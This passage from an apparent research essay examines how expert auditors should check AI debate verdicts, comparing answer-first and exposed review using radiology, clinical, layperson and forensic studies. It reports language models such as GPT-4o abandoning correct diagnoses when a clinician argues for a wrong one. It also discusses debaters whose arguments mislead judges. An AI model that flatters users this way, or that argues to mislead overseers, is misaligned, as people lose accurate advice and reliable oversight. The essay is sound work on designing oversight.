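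The overall gap in agreement looks small partly because most findings were absent and both the AI and the radiologists usually said so. The gap is clearer around the AI's threshold for flagging a finding. Radiologists who saw the output at once were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding if the AI's confidence was just high enough to trigger a flag than if it fell just short. For those who answered first, the increase was 11 points. They rarely revised their answers, so most of their increase probably reflects real differences between the X-rays, and the flag itself may have raised reporting in the other group by roughly 13 points. That effect came mostly from minor findings. The two groups reported almost the same share of flagged findings that needed urgent care (67% and 65%).

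The radiologists who answered first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. Almost all of these changes were towards the AI's answer, but they amounted to only about 5% of the cases where the two had disagreed. The accuracy and agreement figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, at least according to the answer key. By rarely changing their answers, the radiologists avoided the AI's mistakes but also missed most of its corrections.

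Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort and that people dislike reversing a decision. The radiologists who answered first often spent little time on the AI's output. They were also less inclined to ask a colleague about findings they had reported but the AI had not flagged (6% of cases, against 11% in the other group). An auditor who has spent a week on a question may be even more reluctant to start again.

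With only 19 participants, the experiment couldn't detect small differences in accuracy. It also tested a weaker kind of challenge than a debate, because the AI gave a flag and a percentage without an argument. Auditors may find it harder to dismiss a debater who explains why their first answer is wrong.

The result on time applies poorly to debate audits. Both groups of radiologists had to examine the X-ray, so answering first added little work, whereas an exposed auditor can skip most of the solving. In GDPval, grading finished work took 27% as long as doing it. If reading a debate took 27% as long as solving the question, a solve-first audit would take almost five times as long as an exposed one.

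### Physicians who changed their answers more often

Experts sometimes revise their first answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group worked alone with conventional resources, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

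Physicians scored 75% before seeing any AI analysis and 82% after seeing it and revising their answers. Those who saw the AI analysis first scored 85%. The three-point gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

Among the physicians who answered first, scores on those two parts rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%, so they were clearly reconsidering. Unlike the radiologists, they received a written analysis that compared their diagnoses with the AI's and criticised both, and they had to state whether they were keeping or revising their answers. A debate transcript is more like this analysis than like a red flag, and an audit form can require the same explicit decision.

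*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes a similar pattern among junior specialists who made their own diagnosis before seeing an AI agent's suggestions. Each corrected 35% to 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses, but they also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong suggestion.

These physicians had good reason to follow the AI, because it was usually right. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians did with its help. An auditor who reads the transcript behind a wrong verdict faces an argument that has already misled one reader, so the share of harmful changes could be much higher. The trial also used written cases with the relevant facts already gathered, which made them easier than most research questions.

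### Laypeople who answered first

Laypeople seem more willing than the radiologists to abandon a right answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

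When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% when they saw its suggestion at once, and 27% across the three designs combined. The designs did not differ significantly, so the benefit may have come from having time to think rather than from committing to an answer. Participants in the answer-first design made their initial choice without help, so about half of those choices should have been right. If their final accuracy was near the 27% average, many then switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Over all the questions, the three designs did no better (57%) than showing the suggestion at once (56%), because the AI was usually right.

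*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports a larger experiment in which answering first had a small advantage. Online workers estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, or that a borrower would default. Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared difference from the outcome, so a perfect estimate got 1 and a guess of 50% always got 0.75.

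| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's estimate shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| First estimate in the answer-first group | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Final estimate in the answer-first group | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The answer-first group did best of all the groups with human participants, though by only about one point in a hundred. Even their first estimates, made before they saw the algorithm's estimate for that case, scored higher than those of people who never saw the algorithm. Green and Chen attribute this to participants learning to copy the algorithm's approach from its estimates for earlier cases.

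An auditor who alternates between solving and reading could learn from the debaters in the same way. This might make later answers more accurate, but the auditor could also pick up the debaters' habitual mistakes, and the "blind" answers would no longer be independent of the debates. An organiser should therefore collect all of an auditor's first answers before releasing any transcripts.

Participants in the experiment were poor judges of their own accuracy. In the answer-first group, those who felt more confident about their estimates of loan defaults did slightly worse. That group also did not rely more on the algorithm when it was more accurate. Experts may do better at both, but an organiser should test auditors on questions with known answers before using their stated probabilities in any calculation.

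### When the auditor can talk to a model

A finished transcript stays the same whatever the expert thinks. Some audits might also let the expert question the debaters or ask an AI assistant to explain an argument, and then the expert's opinion can change their answers.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first pasted their own diagnoses into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI's second opinion partly repeated the physician's, which may have reduced the benefit of answering first.

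Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the effect on 21 configurations of language models with 61 published medical cases. They first asked each model for a list of possible diagnoses, then repeated the case with a clinician's reasoning attached. When that reasoning omitted the correct diagnosis, the models' lists were 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it on average, and GPT-4o's were 29.8 points less likely. When a clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time, whereas versions of GPT-5 that reasoned for longer did so about 6% to 7% of the time. Those versions were also slow to accept a correct argument when they had been wrong.

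Auditors should therefore keep their blind answer out of any conversation with a model. They can ask it to explain a step without saying whether they believe the step. Otherwise, the model's reply may repeat their own opinion, and they may record it as confirmation.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have a procedure much like the solve-first audit. A fingerprint from a crime scene is often smudged, and an examiner who has seen the suspect's clear print may find that print's features in the smudge. In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI's laboratory moved towards a fixed order of work partly because investigators found that circular reasoning contributed to this error.

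*Sequential Unmasking*, a letter published in 2008, proposed such an order for interpreting DNA samples. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) developed it into linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the crime-scene trace alone, records their conclusions and their confidence in them, and only then sees the suspect's sample. The procedure also limits what the examiner can change afterwards. In a debate audit, the question and its data correspond to the trace, and the transcript corresponds to the suspect's sample.

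Strict limits on changing answers would suit debates less well. The suspect's sample is no evidence about what the smudge looked like, so a change made after seeing it is suspicious, whereas a debater's argument may be an excellent reason to change an answer. The organiser could let auditors change their answers freely but ask another expert to check any switch from an answer the auditor had given with, say, 95% confidence.

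An expanded version of the procedure covers decisions that don't involve comparing two samples. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) says experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A forensic pathologist, for example, would examine the body before reading other material about the case. For a debate, this suggests releasing the question and raw data first, then the candidate answers, the evidence the debaters cited, and finally their arguments. The auditor could record a probability at each stage, which would show whether the evidence or the arguments had changed it. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for planning and recording such a sequence, which an organiser could adapt.

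The evidence that sequential unmasking works is mostly indirect. Experiments show that irrelevant information biases people, so withholding it should help. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared an unknown offender's face with three candidates supposedly found by a computer. They thought a candidate looked more similar if the computer had given a higher similarity score, although the scores were random. All the candidates were innocent, yet 74% of participants picked one of them in this task. This supports hiding scores, but it doesn't show how much the whole procedure improves trained examiners' accuracy. Direct tests of that seem to be rare, and the FBI's adoption of a similar approach isn't one.

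### Re-examining only the disagreements

Reading every transcript takes time, so an organiser may want to release only those where the blind answer conflicts with the verdict. Suppose the judge gets 50 of 1,000 debates wrong, and blind auditors err on 15% of the questions independently of the judge. Their answers conflict with 185 verdicts, of which about 42 are wrong and 143 are correct. In another 7 or 8 debates, the auditor and the judge make the same mistake, so nobody reviews the transcript.

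What happens to the 185 flags depends on how the auditors respond to the transcripts. The table compares three invented possibilities.

| Auditors' response | False alarms withdrawn | Valid flags withdrawn | Flags left | Share of remaining flags that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cling to their first answer | 5% | 5% | 176 | 23% |
| Weigh the arguments well | 80% | 25% | 60 | 53% |
| Believe whoever persuaded the judge | 80% | 80% | 37 | 23% |

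Before reading the transcript, 23% of the flags were valid. Auditors who cling to their flags and auditors who believe the transcript too easily both leave that share unchanged, although they end up with very different numbers of flags. A large fall in the number of flags is therefore not evidence that reading helped. To find out whether it did, the organiser has to use questions with known answers and compare how often auditors withdraw valid flags with how often they withdraw invalid ones.

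Auditors who weigh the arguments well leave about 60 flags, so the measured error rate is 6%, close to the true 5%. This is partly luck, because the roughly 28 remaining false alarms partly cancel out the roughly 18 wrong verdicts the auditors miss. Still, their miss rate is 36%, compared with 60% for the exposed auditor in the earlier example, and both have a false-alarm rate of 3%. If the organiser knew these rates and corrected the count for them, the estimate from 1,000 solve-first audits would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 1.8 for either a blind or an exposed audit of the same size. But the second answer's miss rate is hard to measure, for the same reasons as an exposed auditor's.

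Reviewing only disagreements also biases the result in the judge's favour. Auditors can remove flags on a second look but can't add them, so the measured error rate can only fall. If they ignored the transcripts and tossed a coin over each flag, the rate would drop from 18.5% to about 9%, and the judge would seem to have improved. Even a perfect review would give 4.25% instead of the true 5%, because it would miss the verdicts that both the judge and the auditors got wrong. If the judge and auditors found the same questions hard, and auditors missed 35% of the wrong verdicts, a perfect review would give only 3.25%.

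The same problem arises in discrepant analysis, a way of evaluating a new diagnostic test against an older one. When the two tests disagree about a patient, medical researchers run a third test to decide which was right, but they accept every case where the first two agree. The extra check can raise the new test's measured accuracy but never lower it. The bias is worse if the third test tends to make the same errors as the new one. In the same way, an auditor who settles disagreements by reading the transcript may tend to make the same errors as the judge. GPQA's adjustment for mistakes that experts recognised themselves was also one-sided, since it could only raise the agreement rate.

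The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well. A sample of 200 from the 815 agreements in the example would contain about two shared mistakes, and each would stand for about four in the full set. If the review were perfect, the organiser would add roughly 8 errors to the 42 confirmed flags and recover the true rate of 5%. If the sample happened to contain only one shared mistake, the estimate would be about 4.7%, and if it contained three, about 5.5%. Even if it contained none, there could still be up to about ten among the 815.

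The original auditor is a poor choice for reviewing agreements, because the winning debater's speeches support the answer this auditor already gave and so provide little reason to change it. A fresh expert who answers blind, or a panel, is more likely to find a shared mistake.

Auditors also shouldn't be able to tell why they have received a transcript. If the organiser released transcripts only after disagreements, auditors would know that the judge had chosen a different answer, even with the verdict removed. If the organiser also released transcripts from 200 agreements, 48% of the released transcripts would come from disagreements. The original auditors could read the 200 agreement transcripts just to hide which cases were disagreements, while fresh experts reviewed the same 200 cases. The original auditors would then read 385 transcripts instead of 1,000. If reading took 27% as long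 as solving, this would add about 10% to their time, compared with 27% for reading all 1,000.

### Showing only part of the debate

An organiser can also show auditors only part of the transcript. The simplest restriction is to hide the verdict and any probability the judge gave. The random similarity scores in the face-matching experiment influenced people without any supporting argument, and "the judge was 90% sure" could do the same.

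The auditor could instead see only the evidence that the debaters cited, much like the judges in Khan and colleagues' quotation-only debates. An auditor who has solved the question first could use this evidence to correct a missed fact with little exposure to rhetoric. But removing the arguments also removes any explanation of why the evidence matters, and on a technical question that explanation may be what the auditor was missing.

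A third option is to show the expert only the disputed step, without saying which debater relies on it. In the satellite debate, the organiser could ask a physicist how strongly gravity pulls a slowly sinking satellite forwards, compared with the drag. The physicist can work this out blind, in far less time than it takes to review a long debate, and has no final answer to defend. But the right answer to one step settles the verdict only if the rest of the argument is sound. If both debaters accept a false premise, or neither can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, the organiser will ask about the wrong step.

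Forensic laboratories can guard against suggestion with an evidence line-up, which *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes as matching a trace to the right sample among several decoys. An organiser could do something similar with a disputed step. The physicist might see four values for the forward pull (zero, half the drag, equal to the drag, and twice the drag), two from the debaters and two decoys. An auditor who picks a decoy has probably made a mistake or found a problem with both sides, and either is worth a closer look. The extra options also mean that a guess is right a quarter of the time instead of half.

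Finally, one expert could solve the question without seeing the debate, and another could read the debate. The second expert would have no earlier answer to defend. The organiser could also give the second expert the first one's working, without saying who wrote it, as a third argument alongside the debaters' speeches. This may help when the first expert noticed something that neither debater mentioned.

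The second expert is still an exposed auditor, with the same risk of being misled by the speeches. They also lack the understanding that the first expert gained by solving the problem, which might have helped them spot a false claim. No experiment appears to have compared one expert doing both stages with two experts doing one each. An organiser could run that comparison on debates with known answers. After collecting all the blind answers, they would return half the transcripts to the expert who solved the question and give the other half to someone new. If the new readers withdrew more false alarms without withdrawing more valid flags, the extra expert would be worth considering.
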